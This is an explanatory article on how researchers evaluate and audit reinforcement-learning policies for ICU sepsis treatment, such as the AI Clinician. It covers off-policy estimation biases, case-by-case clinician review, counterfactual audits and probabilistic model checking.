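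Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches by using importance weights to correct a model's predictions where the recorded outcomes differ. Their estimates usually vary less than those from importance sampling alone, but they can be too high if the model's predictions are. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the learned policy did better than the clinicians on a doubly robust estimate. With a weighted estimate that used no model, that advantage disappeared, and never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy.

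### Why giving no drugs can score well

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. If the database doesn't capture how sick they are, untreated patients look like a fair sample of everyone in the same state, and they aren't. Here is an invented example with one decision and a drug that helps everybody:

| Patients in the same recorded state | Clinicians gave the drug to | Deaths if nobody received it | Deaths if everyone received it |
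|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milder cases | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 sicker cases | 90 | 60 | 40 |

The 90 untreated patients are 80 milder cases, of whom 8 die, and 10 sicker cases, of whom 6 die. Importance sampling gives all 90 the same weight and estimates a mortality of 14 in 90, or 16%, for a policy of never giving the drug. The policy's true mortality is 35%, higher than the 25.5% under the clinicians, but the estimate makes it seem much better than their care.

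If the database did distinguish the two groups, each untreated milder patient would have a weight of 1.25 and each untreated sicker patient a weight of 10. The estimate would then be the correct 35%. The effective sample size would fall from 90 to 36, so in this example the incorrect estimate of 16% looks more precise. Adding patients would make the 16% look even more precise without correcting it.

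The estimate also fails if clinicians gave the drug to all 100 sicker patients, even with perfect records of severity. The data would then include no untreated sicker patients to reweight, so the weighted formula would give an estimate of 10% based on the milder cases alone. A reliable estimate requires overlap, meaning that for every kind of patient, clinicians sometimes gave the treatment that the new policy would choose.

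Developers can look for gaps in overlap by counting, but they can't detect unrecorded severity that way. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, point out that no test on the data can establish that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Clinicians have to judge whether such completeness is plausible. In sepsis it usually isn't, because the records omit bedside cues that affect the dose.

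### The dispute over the AI Clinician's estimate

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed this pattern in the AI Clinician paper. Komorowski's team had built 500 versions of the model and, for each, estimated the value of a policy of giving no drugs. In most versions, that policy scored higher than the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues argued that the estimator was unfair to clinicians. Some very sick patients die despite good care, and those deaths lower the clinicians' score. The deaths hardly affect the policy's score if it would have treated those patients differently, because the estimator then gives them almost no weight.

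In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, and said it therefore can't be compared with the others. They denied that the same bias explains the AI Clinician's score, because a policy that benefited from this bias would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas the AI Clinician would have raised the share of time patients in the test hospitals spent on vasopressors from 17% to 30%.

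The reply correctly notes that the AI Clinician is not effectively a no-drug policy, but the same error can be harder to recognize in other policies. Patients who happened to receive a low vasopressor dose and little fluid throughout may also have been unusual, for instance because they responded quickly. An estimator that ranks withholding all treatment above ordinary intensive care has failed a basic test. The reply acknowledges that the estimator and its confidence interval may be biased, but it gives no way to tell how much of this error remains in the AI Clinician's score.

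In the rough check above, a discount of 0.99, about 14 steps and the test hospitals' mortality of 16.4% imply a value of about 58 for the clinicians, close to the 56.9 that Komorowski's team reported. Under the same assumptions, the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to between one and two deaths per 100 patients. The undiscounted figure of about 8 deaths per 100 would apply only if the patients with most of the weight had very short records, and then we could infer little about typical patients from the estimate.

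In the original paper, Komorowski's team also kept the AI Clinician fixed and repeated the evaluation with 500 different estimates of how clinicians behave. The lower confidence limit for the policy exceeded the upper limit for the clinicians in 66.4% of these runs. In the remaining third or so, the data didn't clearly separate the two, although only the estimate of the clinicians' behaviour had changed. The policies can also be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues regrouped patients into 100 states from a different random starting point, the new policy agreed with the old one on only about 26% of treatment choices. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who also worked on the AI Clinician, contributed to that paper.

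Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the system doesn't settle the matter. They used records from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs and 40% of whom died, and divided the records into one-hour blocks. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to about 30% mortality. The reply fairly objected that this was a different model, and that selecting only treated patients removes one of the hardest decisions, when to start treatment.

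### Low mortality where doctors agreed

The AI Clinician paper's other argument is that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the recommended ones. This argument is easier to understand but in some ways more misleading. Mortality rose as doses moved further above or below the recommendation, so the graph is U-shaped, with the policy apparently at the safest point.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own learned policy, for one that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. All three graphs had the U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. For the policy of no treatment, the gap is the dose that the patient received, so the graph shows that patients on high doses die more often. The other policies produce nearly the same graph because most dose levels are tiny compared with the highest one, so any recommendation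 below the highest level is close to zero on the graph's scale. The patients whose doses agreed with the policy were therefore mainly those who weren't very ill.

The averaging causes another problem, which Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in their reply. The original graph averaged each patient's gap over time, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. Adding up the absolute differences gave a different result.

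The graphs also differed between databases. Jeter and colleagues observed that giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended nearly doubled mortality in the Boston data but made no difference in the test hospitals. The reply attributed the difference partly to the small Boston test set and added that trials hadn't established whether restricting fluid is harmful. If that is right, the graph can't support the recommended fluid doses either.

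### Newer studies

Newer studies tend to report several estimates. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) evaluated policies on MIMIC-IV with three standard methods, including weighted importance sampling. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) used simulated roll-outs, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. It also mixed 5% random choice into its estimate of the clinicians' policy, which keeps the weights from becoming extremely large when a patient received a treatment that the estimate gave a near-zero probability.

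Reporting several methods is an improvement, since a developer can otherwise pick the one with the most favorable result. *Position* reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data, in which the algorithms' performance varied significantly with the metric and with the definition of states, actions and rewards. But agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four use the same table and can be wrong in the same direction if the table omits why doctors acted.

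*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines one such omission, which is that the records don't label the patients whose vasopressors staff stopped as part of a move to comfort care. The paper cites studies in which withdrawal of life support preceded 0% to 84% of deaths in intensive care. Komorowski's team had tried to exclude these patients by removing anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours, but this rule would miss a patient who died two days later.

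Other researchers calculate how much unrecorded information it would take to change the result. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) applied such a method to sepsis treatment in MIMIC-III. Gutman and colleagues propose that a system should make no recommendation if the plausible range for a treatment's effect includes both benefit and harm. They developed this rule for a single decision, such as the diuretic dose for a patient with heart failure and a new kidney injury. Extending it to a dozen linked decisions is much harder.

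*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines overlap in ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that other researchers built from MIMIC-III. It has 713 states and 25 treatments, but clinicians gave the treatment more than 20 times in only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-treatment pairs. Its developers had to assume what happens in the other 87%. By default, a rare treatment has the average effect of the common ones in that state. An alternative setting assumes that the patient dies.

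Under the default, the estimated survival rate is 78% both for treatments chosen at random and for the clinicians' choices. Under the alternative, which assumes death, the estimates are 1% for random treatment and 42% for the clinicians. Alif and colleagues proved that assuming death gives a lower limit on a policy's true value, provided that the probabilities for common treatments are correct. The default gives an upper limit only if rare treatments are no better than common ones. A comparison is safe if one policy's lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. Among comparisons that involved rare treatments, 46.3% were safe when rare treatments were assumed to be no better than common ones, and 6.6% were safe without that assumption.

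Without the assumption, none of the 19 policies in a second set was certain to beat the clinicians. The best policy restricted to common treatments had 87.5% survival, but the clinicians' survival could have been as high as 89.2%. These limits are also too narrow, because they ignore errors in the probabilities for common treatments. When the researchers estimated those probabilities in simulators with known answers, about one in ten of the comparisons judged safe was wrong.

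### What a reviewer should demand

A reviewer should first ask for the overlap in each patient state, meaning how many patients received the recommended treatment and in what share of cases clinicians chose it. If only three patients in a state received the recommended dose, the software should give no recommendation there, whatever its average score. The reviewer should then ask for the effective sample size and its definition, the largest weight, and the age, severity and length of stay of the patients who have most of the weight. A clinician can use these details to see whether the estimate concerns the patients in the intended-use statement or mainly people who were about to leave intensive care.

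The developers should also run every estimator on simple policies, including never treating, treating at random, following the clinicians' most common choice in each state, and following the clinicians' actual pattern of care. If never treating scores best, the reviewer should reject the estimate for the learned policy as well. A sensible ranking doesn't establish that the estimator is right, but the test takes almost no extra work and would have caught the problem in 2018.

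Any claimed benefit needs an uncertainty interval. Resampling the patients accounts only for chance variation, so the developers should also repeat the calculation with different groupings of patient states and different estimates of the clinicians' behaviour. They should also show how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to erase the benefit. Converting the result into deaths per 100 patients would help clinicians judge whether it is plausible, since most intensive care doctors would question a predicted mortality of 1% in sepsis.

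Finally, developers should test the policy on records from a second hospital without retraining it. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study of when to start vasopressin, describes a policy trained on 3,608 patients. The study used records from several Californian hospitals and three other American databases. Developers should re-estimate the clinicians' behaviour for each hospital and use the same outcome throughout, which wasn't possible in the AI Clinician's test. A policy that does well at only one hospital may have learned local habits. Success at both is better evidence, but doctors everywhere give more drugs to sicker patients, so the same bias can make the policy look good at both hospitals.

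## How clinicians review a policy's recommendations case by case

A policy's estimated benefit is an average over thousands of decisions, so it can look good even if the policy recommends something absurd for one kind of patient. A doctor who reads a single chart beside the policy's advice can often spot such an error in minutes. Choosing which charts to read is harder, and so is finding out whether an odd recommendation is isolated or comes from a fault that affects many patients.

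### Trajectory inspection

Ji and colleagues developed a procedure for this, called trajectory inspection, and tried it on the AI Clinician, which they rebuilt from its published code. It has five steps:

1. Select patients for whom the policy recommends surprisingly aggressive treatment, or for whom the model predicts a surprisingly good outcome.
2. Simulate several roll-outs for each patient and compare them with the recorded course and the doctors' notes.
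3. Form a hypothesis about what could have produced anything implausible.
4. Test the hypothesis across the whole dataset.
5. Change the design and start again.

The procedure works for any policy that comes with a learned model of how patients respond, which is needed to simulate roll-outs. The team looked at extremes because they expected faults to concentrate there. To find aggressive treatments, they searched for states in which clinicians had chosen the recommended action at most 1% of the time, and found 15. To find surprising outcomes, they simulated five roll-outs from each test patient's first state and looked for states where the simulated patients did much better than the real ones.

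Simulated survival for a patient who died is a reason to read the patient's notes, but it isn't an error in itself. If patients in some state truly have an 80% chance of surviving, all five roll-outs will end in survival about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx 0.33$), whatever happened to the real patient.

### A heart operation and a lung tumour

One patient the team chose was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, she was in a state with mostly normal measurements. Clinicians most often gave patients in that state no vasopressor and 30 ml of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep the drip line open. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kg per minute. Her notes described signs of fluid in the lungs about 12 hours into the stay, and doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid, so the recommended treatment would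 probably have increased her risk of fluid overload. She went home five days after the operation.

Her roll-outs were strange in other ways. In two of the five, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most she was still on the drug when she left. Staff would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and monitor her before discharging her from the unit. Vasopressors raise blood pressure within half an hour, but the simulated pressure barely changed in the next four-hour block. In one roll-out, the pressure took about eight hours to respond to a much higher dose.

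The other patient was a man who had collapsed. Doctors found a large amount of fluid around his right lung and a mass that turned out to be stage IIIA lung cancer. He improved quickly once they drained the fluid, and they began to reduce his vasopressors after 44 hours. But the cancer remained, and 12 days after the end of his trajectory, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. He died soon afterwards. In all five roll-outs, the policy used little fluid and vasopressor, and he was alive after 90 days. Neither treats lung cancer, so no choice open to the policy could plausibly have produced that result.

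The model had no variable for cancer. The published code also omits the Elixhauser index, a score for chronic illnesses that is one of the AI Clinician's 48 variables. The index might not have helped in this case, because doctors found the tumour only after the man arrived.

### Tracing the faults

Two patients can't establish that a model is wrong, so Ji and colleagues turned each oddity into a question about the whole dataset.

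They traced the early departures to the way the code ends each patient's record. It cuts the record off at 20 steps, or 80 hours, and adds an artificial final move to "alive at 90 days" or "dead", so a patient who is still critically ill at step 20 appears to leave intensive care then. The model doesn't account for how long a patient has been there, so it spreads these endings over all the steps instead of confining them to step 20. If a tenth of the recorded visits to some state of severe illness happened at step 20, the model would give every patient in that state at least a 10% chance of leaving within four hours, including one who had just arrived. After five steps in such states, 41% of the simulated patients would have left.

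To check that the learned policy wasn't responsible, the team simulated patients under the clinicians' own pattern of treatment. The recorded lengths of stay formed a bell shape, whereas the simulated stays were most often short, with longer stays steadily less common. The AI Clinician's developers had compared average lengths of stay in their 2019 reply, but averages can match even when the distributions differ. Their close match on mortality doesn't rule out this difference either, because a simulated patient who leaves too early still counts as a survivor or a death.

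The aggressive recommendation for the surgical patient came from a very small sample. Clinicians had given the recommended combination in her state six times, and all six patients survived. They had given the usual treatment 161 times, and 148 of those patients (92%) survived. The algorithm compares averages without considering how many patients are behind them, so the rare treatment looked better. If the true probability of survival is $p$, the chance of six survivors in a row is $p^6$. Setting this to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval, gives

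$$p=0.025^{1/6}\approx 0.54$$

Six survivors out of six are compatible with a true survival rate as low as 54%. The interval for the usual treatment runs from about 87% to 96%. If the rare treatment were as good as the usual one, all six patients would still survive 60% of the time. Six patients also meet the AI Clinician's minimum of five. The rare treatment would need 44 survivors out of 44 for the lower end of its interval to reach 92%.

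The search for the best action makes this worse. Suppose clinicians gave ten rare treatments to six patients each, and true survival with all of them is 80%. The probability that at least one has a perfect record is

$$1-(1-0.8^6)^{10}\approx 0.95$$

An algorithm that picks the highest average would then nearly always choose one of these inferior treatments over the usual one. (The real algorithm works through the patients' next states instead of counting survivors directly, but it has the same weakness.)

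Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where clinicians had chosen the policy's recommended action least often. Clinicians had chosen it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for their most common choice. These states account for 26.2% of all recorded steps, so the problem isn't confined to a few unusual patients. In 99 of them the common choice included no vasopressor, while the policy recommended one in 87 states and a large dose in 49. Much of this apparent preference for vasopressors could be noise, because 20 of the 24 alternatives to a common choice without a vasopressor include one, and ten include a large dose. Picking an alternative at random would therefore recommend a vasopressor in about 83 states and a large dose in about 42.

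*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) offers some support for this reading. In preliminary results, including the clinicians' treatments didn't significantly improve predictions of how the severity of patients' sepsis would change. If the records contain so little information about the effects of treatment, an algorithm that must pick the best one will often choose based on chance differences in the data.

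The third oddity, discharge on vasopressors, was also widespread.

| Trajectories that ended in survival | Still on a vasopressor | On a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Training records cut at step 20 | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated roll-outs | 52.8% | 31.2% |

The code keeps only the highest dose in each block, so a patient who came off vasopressors early in the last block appears to have been discharged while still on them. Cutting records at step 20 adds patients who really were on vasopressors but had not yet been discharged. These two faults explain how the model could treat discharge on vasopressors as possible, but they don't obviously explain a rise from 5% to more than half. The policy's frequent vasopressor recommendations presumably account for much of the rest.

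### Changing the design

Ji and colleagues recommended better data preparation, more attention to sample size and a better reward, but did not report a repaired policy. Some repairs follow fairly directly from the faults. Developers can assign a separate final state to patients who are still in intensive care when the record ends, with a value that reflects how such patients usually fare. They can also restrict the policy to treatments that clinicians gave often enough to judge.

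The reward is harder to fix. The policy lost 100 points for the lung cancer patient's death, the same as for a death that better dosing could have prevented. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used discharge summaries to tell such deaths apart. They had a language model score each patient's course from 1 to 5. A death after a rapid and possibly preventable decline scores 1, a death after a largely irreversible illness scores 2, and survivors score 3 to 5 depending on their recovery. The team then learned a reward from comparisons between patients with different scores.

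Policies trained with this reward were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support. Mortality was similar to mortality under policies trained on outcomes alone. These results still come from past records. The policy doesn't use the notes when it recommends a dose, so a doctor's note about a tumour still couldn't change the recommendation.

### Other ways to show a policy to clinicians

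Trajectory inspection can miss a fault that produces ordinary-looking advice, because reviewers see only extreme cases. Only one of the team's four authors, Sanjat Kanjilal, was a physician, and another doctor might have noticed different things. Other researchers have tried to make the whole policy small enough to read.

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) focuses on situations where clinicians disagree. The study used 15,653 intensive care stays with low blood pressure and considered four treatment options: nothing, fluid, a vasopressor or both. An algorithm searched for groups of similar patients who had received different treatments, and reduced 102,844 time points to 19 "decision regions". Outside these regions the policy follows usual practice, and inside them it chooses among options that clinicians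 commonly used. Clinicians can therefore read every recommendation. The restriction also helps with overlap, and the effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

After several rounds of feedback from clinicians, the team added variables and focused on patients with a mean pressure below 65 mmHg. Even so, the final inspection found that two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment in the two regions with the most severe low pressure, which would leave the patients in most danger untreated. The team suggests that the algorithm found little benefit in treating these patients because they often died whatever doctors did.

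This approach can't audit an existing policy such as the AI Clinician, because it builds its own policy. It also leaves out doses, so it would miss an overdose. The averages for a decision region can combine patients whom a doctor would treat differently. If clinicians all make the same mistake, there is no decision region to inspect.

Zhang and colleagues also read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the recommendation. The notes contained general plans, such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons for specific choices. This also limits trajectory inspection, because a reviewer can learn from the notes that a patient has cancer but may not learn why a doctor chose a particular dose.

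Clinicians can also review the records behind an estimated benefit instead of the recommendations. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, calculated how much the estimate would change without each recorded step:

$$\tilde I_j=\frac{|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|}{|\hat v|}$$

Here $\hat v$ is the policy's estimated value from all the data and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without step $j$. The team applied this to 346 patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Of 6,863 recorded steps, six changed the estimate by more than 5%, and an intensive care doctor examined those six.

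One step changed the estimate by 29%. It showed a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so the doctor concluded that the reading was either an error or a harmless dip. When the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal value, the step lost its influence. In another flagged step, a patient deteriorated but received fluid only in the next time block. The doctor attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp, and moving the fluid one block earlier removed the flag.

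The time-stamp correction is harder to accept because staff may really have been late. The flag could disappear after the edit whether or not they were, so its disappearance doesn't show that the edit was right. Someone should check the original chart before changing the data. The method can also miss a bias that affects thousands of records slightly, such as the one caused by cutting every trajectory at step 20, because no single step then matters much.

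Lan, Yu and Charles, in *From Black Box to Bedside*, convert a neural network's sepsis policy into a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient that ends in a recommendation. The trees had a fidelity of at least 0.998 to the original policy, so a clinician who reads the tree sees nearly everything the policy does. If fidelity means the share of matching recommendations, though, the remainder could be as many as 200 in every 100,000, and those could include the most dangerous ones. A tree also doesn't reveal whether a rule reflects the effect of a treatment or the reason doctors gave it. (Other researchers rank the inputs that most affect a neural policy, which gives clinicians even less to argue with.)

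The same study reports that "clinician agreement" rose from 0.231 to 0.906 after the researchers trained the policy to stay closer to recorded care. The figure appears to measure agreement with past treatment, not clinicians' opinions of the trees, and the abstract mentions no clinician review.

### Testing a policy on altered patients

Reviewers can also change a patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes sensibly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* calls its version of this test a Counterfactual Clinical Audit. For each of 15 lactate levels, the researchers set every lactate value in the test patients' recent records to that level, left everything else unchanged and recorded the recommended treatment. Sepsis guidelines use high lactate as a sign that a patient may need more treatment, so the recommended dose should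 generally rise as lactate rises.

Researchers compared a policy that imitates clinicians and uses previous doses as an input with a policy of their own design that ignores previous doses. As lactate rose, the imitating policy's overall treatment intensity, which combines fluid and vasopressor, fell by about 15% before partly recovering at extreme levels. Under the other policy, intensity rose steadily by about 10%. Fitted Q-evaluation had scored the imitating policy slightly higher (65.3 versus 63.4), so the usual estimate did not reveal the problem. The researchers attribute the fall to unlabelled comfort-care patients in the records, but this remains a hypothesis.

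The audit also compared a fall in blood pressure alone with the same fall accompanied by a faster heart rate and higher lactate. The imitating policy changed its recommended vasopressor dose almost identically in both cases. On MIMIC-IV, it recommended less vasopressor when all three measurements got worse.

An audit like this can find a dangerous pattern that no single chart would reveal, and developers can run it after every update. But a bad policy can still pass, because the lactate test uses a rank correlation, which gives a perfect score whenever the recommended dose keeps rising with lactate, however small or excessive the doses are. Changing one measurement at a time can also create patients who couldn't exist, such as someone with extreme lactate and otherwise reassuring results.

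Both authors work in engineering schools, and the paper describes no clinician review. The remaining test lowers a policy's score for responding to random changes in creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. A clinician might have questioned this test, because failing kidneys can be a good reason to give fluid more cautiously.

### When reviewers reject the unfamiliar

Developers may object that clinicians will reject any recommendation they wouldn't make themselves. This is a serious problem for a policy meant to improve on usual care, because its best recommendations could look like mistakes to the clinicians reviewing them.

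Some objections clearly reflect more than habit. The surgical patient had fluid in her lungs, and a simulation in which a drug takes eight hours to work is wrong whatever a unit's customs are. Clinical reviewers can also accept recommendations that depart from usual practice. In one of the decision regions for low blood pressure, clinicians usually gave a vasopressor to patients whose pressure was only slightly low. Two versions of the policy recommended no treatment, and Zhang's team, which included clinicians, thought this might be reasonable because the patients' other measurements looked normal.

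Reviewers also disagree with human colleagues, so their objections to a model's recommendations are hard to interpret without a baseline. Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, had ten clinicians review 799 visits. Each reviewer saw a list of diagnoses and orders from one of two AI models or the treating clinician, without knowing which. They marked entries they disagreed with and added missing ones. For diagnoses, the median was one disagreement per visit for all three sources. For orders, it was zero for the treating clinician and one or two for the models. Reviewers therefore remained critical without knowing the source, though the models also listed more orders for them to reject.

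Even when blinding removes clinicians' prejudice against a machine, they can still be prejudiced against an unusual dose. The models in that study imitated clinicians, so their suggestions tended to look familiar. Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, plan to ask 350 critical care clinicians whether treatment plans came from an AI system or from the doctors who treated the patients. If the clinicians can't tell, the researchers would take that as a preliminary sign of safety. But a policy could pass this test by copying a common mistake, or fail it because it improves on usual care. The protocol also collects ratings of safety and appropriateness, which should be more useful to a hospital.

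Written reasons help where blinding can't, because a data scientist can test a specific objection. "Nobody leaves intensive care on this drug" leads directly to the comparison of 4.9% with 52.8%, while "We never do that" is too vague to test. If a reviewer objects but can't give a reason that anyone could check, the team should record the disagreement as unresolved, since the policy's recommendation may be wrong or may be worth studying in a trial.

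### Running a review session

A manageable session might involve three intensive care doctors, a nurse who adjusts infusions, a data scientist and 40 cases. Half the cases could be extremes, chosen as in trajectory inspection or from the hazard list, and the other half chosen at random. Only the random half can be used to estimate how often the policy gives bad advice. Even if the reviewers have no serious objection to any of those 20 cases, a rate of about 15% is still plausible by the $3/n$ rule, so case review is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out.

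The mix should include recommendations that resemble what clinicians did, because otherwise reviewers soon learn to expect strange ones. Nagendran and colleagues' prescribing experiment with the AI Clinician included three patients for whom both recommended doses were close to the doses actually given, three for whom only the vasopressor dose was close, and three for whom only the fluid dose was.

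Software can make it easier to find cases. HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU* describes AI Clinician Explorer, which lets clinicians filter patients, view their trajectories and compare recommendations with the treatment given. For the first judgement, however, the organizer should hide which treatment was recommended by labelling the two A and B in random order. Reviewers should see only what staff knew at the time, because a doctor who knows that the patient died will judge the same dose more harshly. The organizer should also withhold any explanation of the recommendation, since explanations can make clinicians more confident in it.

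The review form should have separate questions for fluid, vasopressor and timing. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use sepsis recommendations on real cases. The clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, so a single "agree" or "disagree" question would miss much of what they think. For each part, a reviewer could choose "acceptable", "unsafe" or "can't tell", then write down the reason and the fact in the chart that supports it.

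Reviewers should judge the recommendations alone before any discussion, so that the most senior doctor doesn't decide for everyone. Tan and colleagues similarly had three clinicians independently score 150 discharge summaries to check their language model. Once reviewers have finished, the organizer can measure how far they agree beyond chance. If two reviewers each accept 80% of recommendations, they will agree on 68% by chance ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), so 84% agreement would be only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Low agreement may mean that the form is unclear or that the right treatment is uncertain, and the discussion should establish which.

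The organizer should reveal the sources, outcomes and roll-outs only after this step. The group then sorts the written reasons into possible faults, and the data scientist works out what pattern each fault would produce across the dataset. For example, if a reviewer suspects that the policy ignores recent surgery, the data scientist can compare the policy's recommended doses for patients with and without recent surgery with the doses clinicians gave each group. After a repair, the next session needs new patients, because developers can easily correct the recommendations reviewers complained about without correcting the underlying fault.

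## Checking every outcome of a policy with a model checker

Forty reviewed cases can't show how often a policy would lead patients into danger over a whole stay. Simulated roll-outs can cover more cases, but they can miss rare events. If an event happens to 1 patient in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 roll-outs will never produce it. A probabilistic model checker is software that calculates the probability of a stated event without sampling. It does this by accounting for every possible path through a model of care, which is made up of states, treatments and transition probabilities.

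*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this method to a sepsis treatment policy. COOL-MC is a tool that connects learned policies to Storm, an existing model checker.

### A model with four states

Gross introduces the method with a toy model. A patient starts in state 0, may pass through state 1, and ends in survival or death.

| State | Treatment | What can happen next |
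|---|---|---|
| 0 | a0 | State 1 (probability 0.7) or survival (0.3) |
| 0 | a1 | State 1 (0.4) or death (0.6) |
| 1 | a0 | Survival (0.8) or death (0.2) |

We can calculate the probability of survival by working backwards. A patient in state 1 survives with probability 0.8, so with treatment a0 throughout, the probability of survival from the start is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Starting with a1 gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, because a1 never leads directly to survival. There are no other fixed policies in this model, so 0.86 is the best possible result and 0.32 is the worst.

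In a realistic model, patients can return to a state they have already left, so there is no end to work back from. The model checker instead sets up one equation for each state,

$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,p(s')$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of eventually surviving from state $s$, and $\pi(s)$ is the policy's treatment there. As before, $T$ gives the transition probabilities. With $p$ fixed at 1 for survival and 0 for death, the checker solves all the equations together. To find the best or worst result that any policy could achieve, it uses the treatment with the highest or lowest value in each equation. The AI Clinician's developers found their policy with a similar calculation, but a model checker can apply it to many events besides survival.

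### Describing events along a path

Gross's queries use two kinds of event. "Eventually" means that the patient reaches a certain kind of state at some point. "Until" means that one condition holds at every step until another comes true. In the notation, $\Diamond$ stands for eventually, $\mathcal U$ for until, $\neg$ for not and $\wedge$ for and. The probability of eventually surviving is

$$P_{=?}(\Diamond\,\text{survived})$$

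and the probability of surviving without ever having low blood pressure is

$$P_{=?}(\neg\text{low\_bp}\ \,\mathcal U\ \,\text{survived})$$

Replacing the subscript with "max" or "min" gives the highest or lowest probability that any policy could achieve.

Suppose state 1 in the toy model represents low blood pressure. With a0 throughout, 70% of patients have low pressure at some point, and the other 30% survive without it. Starting with a1 reduces the share with low pressure to 40%, but only because the other 60% die first. The policy with the fewest cases of low pressure therefore also has the most deaths. A minimum can be misleading in this way whenever patients can die before the event happens.

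### Limits on every policy in ICU-Sepsis

Gross used ICU-Sepsis, the simulated environment in which Alif and colleagues studied overlap. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (*ICU-Sepsis*, 2024) built it to test learning algorithms and mostly kept the AI Clinician's data processing, four-hour blocks and 25 treatments. Besides the 713 groups of patients, it has three states for survival, death and the end of a stay. Gross added a starting state that assigns patients to the groups in the proportions found in the records, for a total of 717 states.

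In the model file, each state is only a number. COOL-MC looks up the average values of 47 measurements for the group that the number represents and attaches labels that a query can use. For example, Gross labelled a state as severe organ failure if its average SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, was in the top quarter. A state was labelled as low blood pressure if its average mean pressure was in the bottom quarter. Writing all 47 measurements directly into the model produced files of several gigabytes, which exhausted the computer's memory.

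Storm then calculated limits over all possible policies. Gross reported only the minimum for some events.

| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having severe organ failure | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ failure and high lactate together | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.5274 | |
| Severe organ failure at some point | 0.4428 | |
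| Severe organ failure and low blood pressure together | 0.1865 | |
| Death without severe organ failure first | 0.0504 | |
| Death without low blood pressure first | 0.0532 | |

Gross interprets the figure of 0.0504 as deaths that occur "even under the most favorable policy". But a policy can lower this figure by letting patients develop severe organ failure before they die, so the policy that achieves the minimum may be terrible. The minimum of 0.4428 for severe organ failure presumably includes patients who already have it when they arrive, which no treatment in the unit could prevent.

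Treatment could also do worse than the lowest survival, 0.633, because the environment's default setting gives rare treatments the average effect of the common ones, of which there are about three per state. The range from 0.633 to 0.8751 therefore shows how much the choice among common treatments matters in the model, but not the effect of a dose no doctor would consider.

### Training behind a shield

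Storm can produce the best policy by itself, but only as a list of treatments for numbered states. Gross wanted a neural network that reads the 47 measurements, because it could in principle also recommend treatment for a patient who doesn't match any group exactly. Gross first trained the network to copy Storm's optimal policy, then trained it further on 25,000 simulated stays with a shield in place.

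A shield is software that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that a rule disallows. In the toy model, a shield that allowed only the best treatment would change a1 to a0 in state 0. Gross's shield worked the same way. Storm had already identified every optimal treatment for each state, and whenever the network chose any other treatment, the shield replaced it with a randomly chosen optimal one.

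The trained network's probability of survival was 0.8751, the best possible. This result is less impressive because the network had learned from the correct answers and the shield had corrected every departure from them. Gross also had to solve the full model first to build the shield. COOL-MC's main advantage is that it can check a policy when the full model is too large to solve, but developers couldn't build this kind of shield in that case. Gross suggests that developers could train on a smaller model and check the resulting policy on the larger one.

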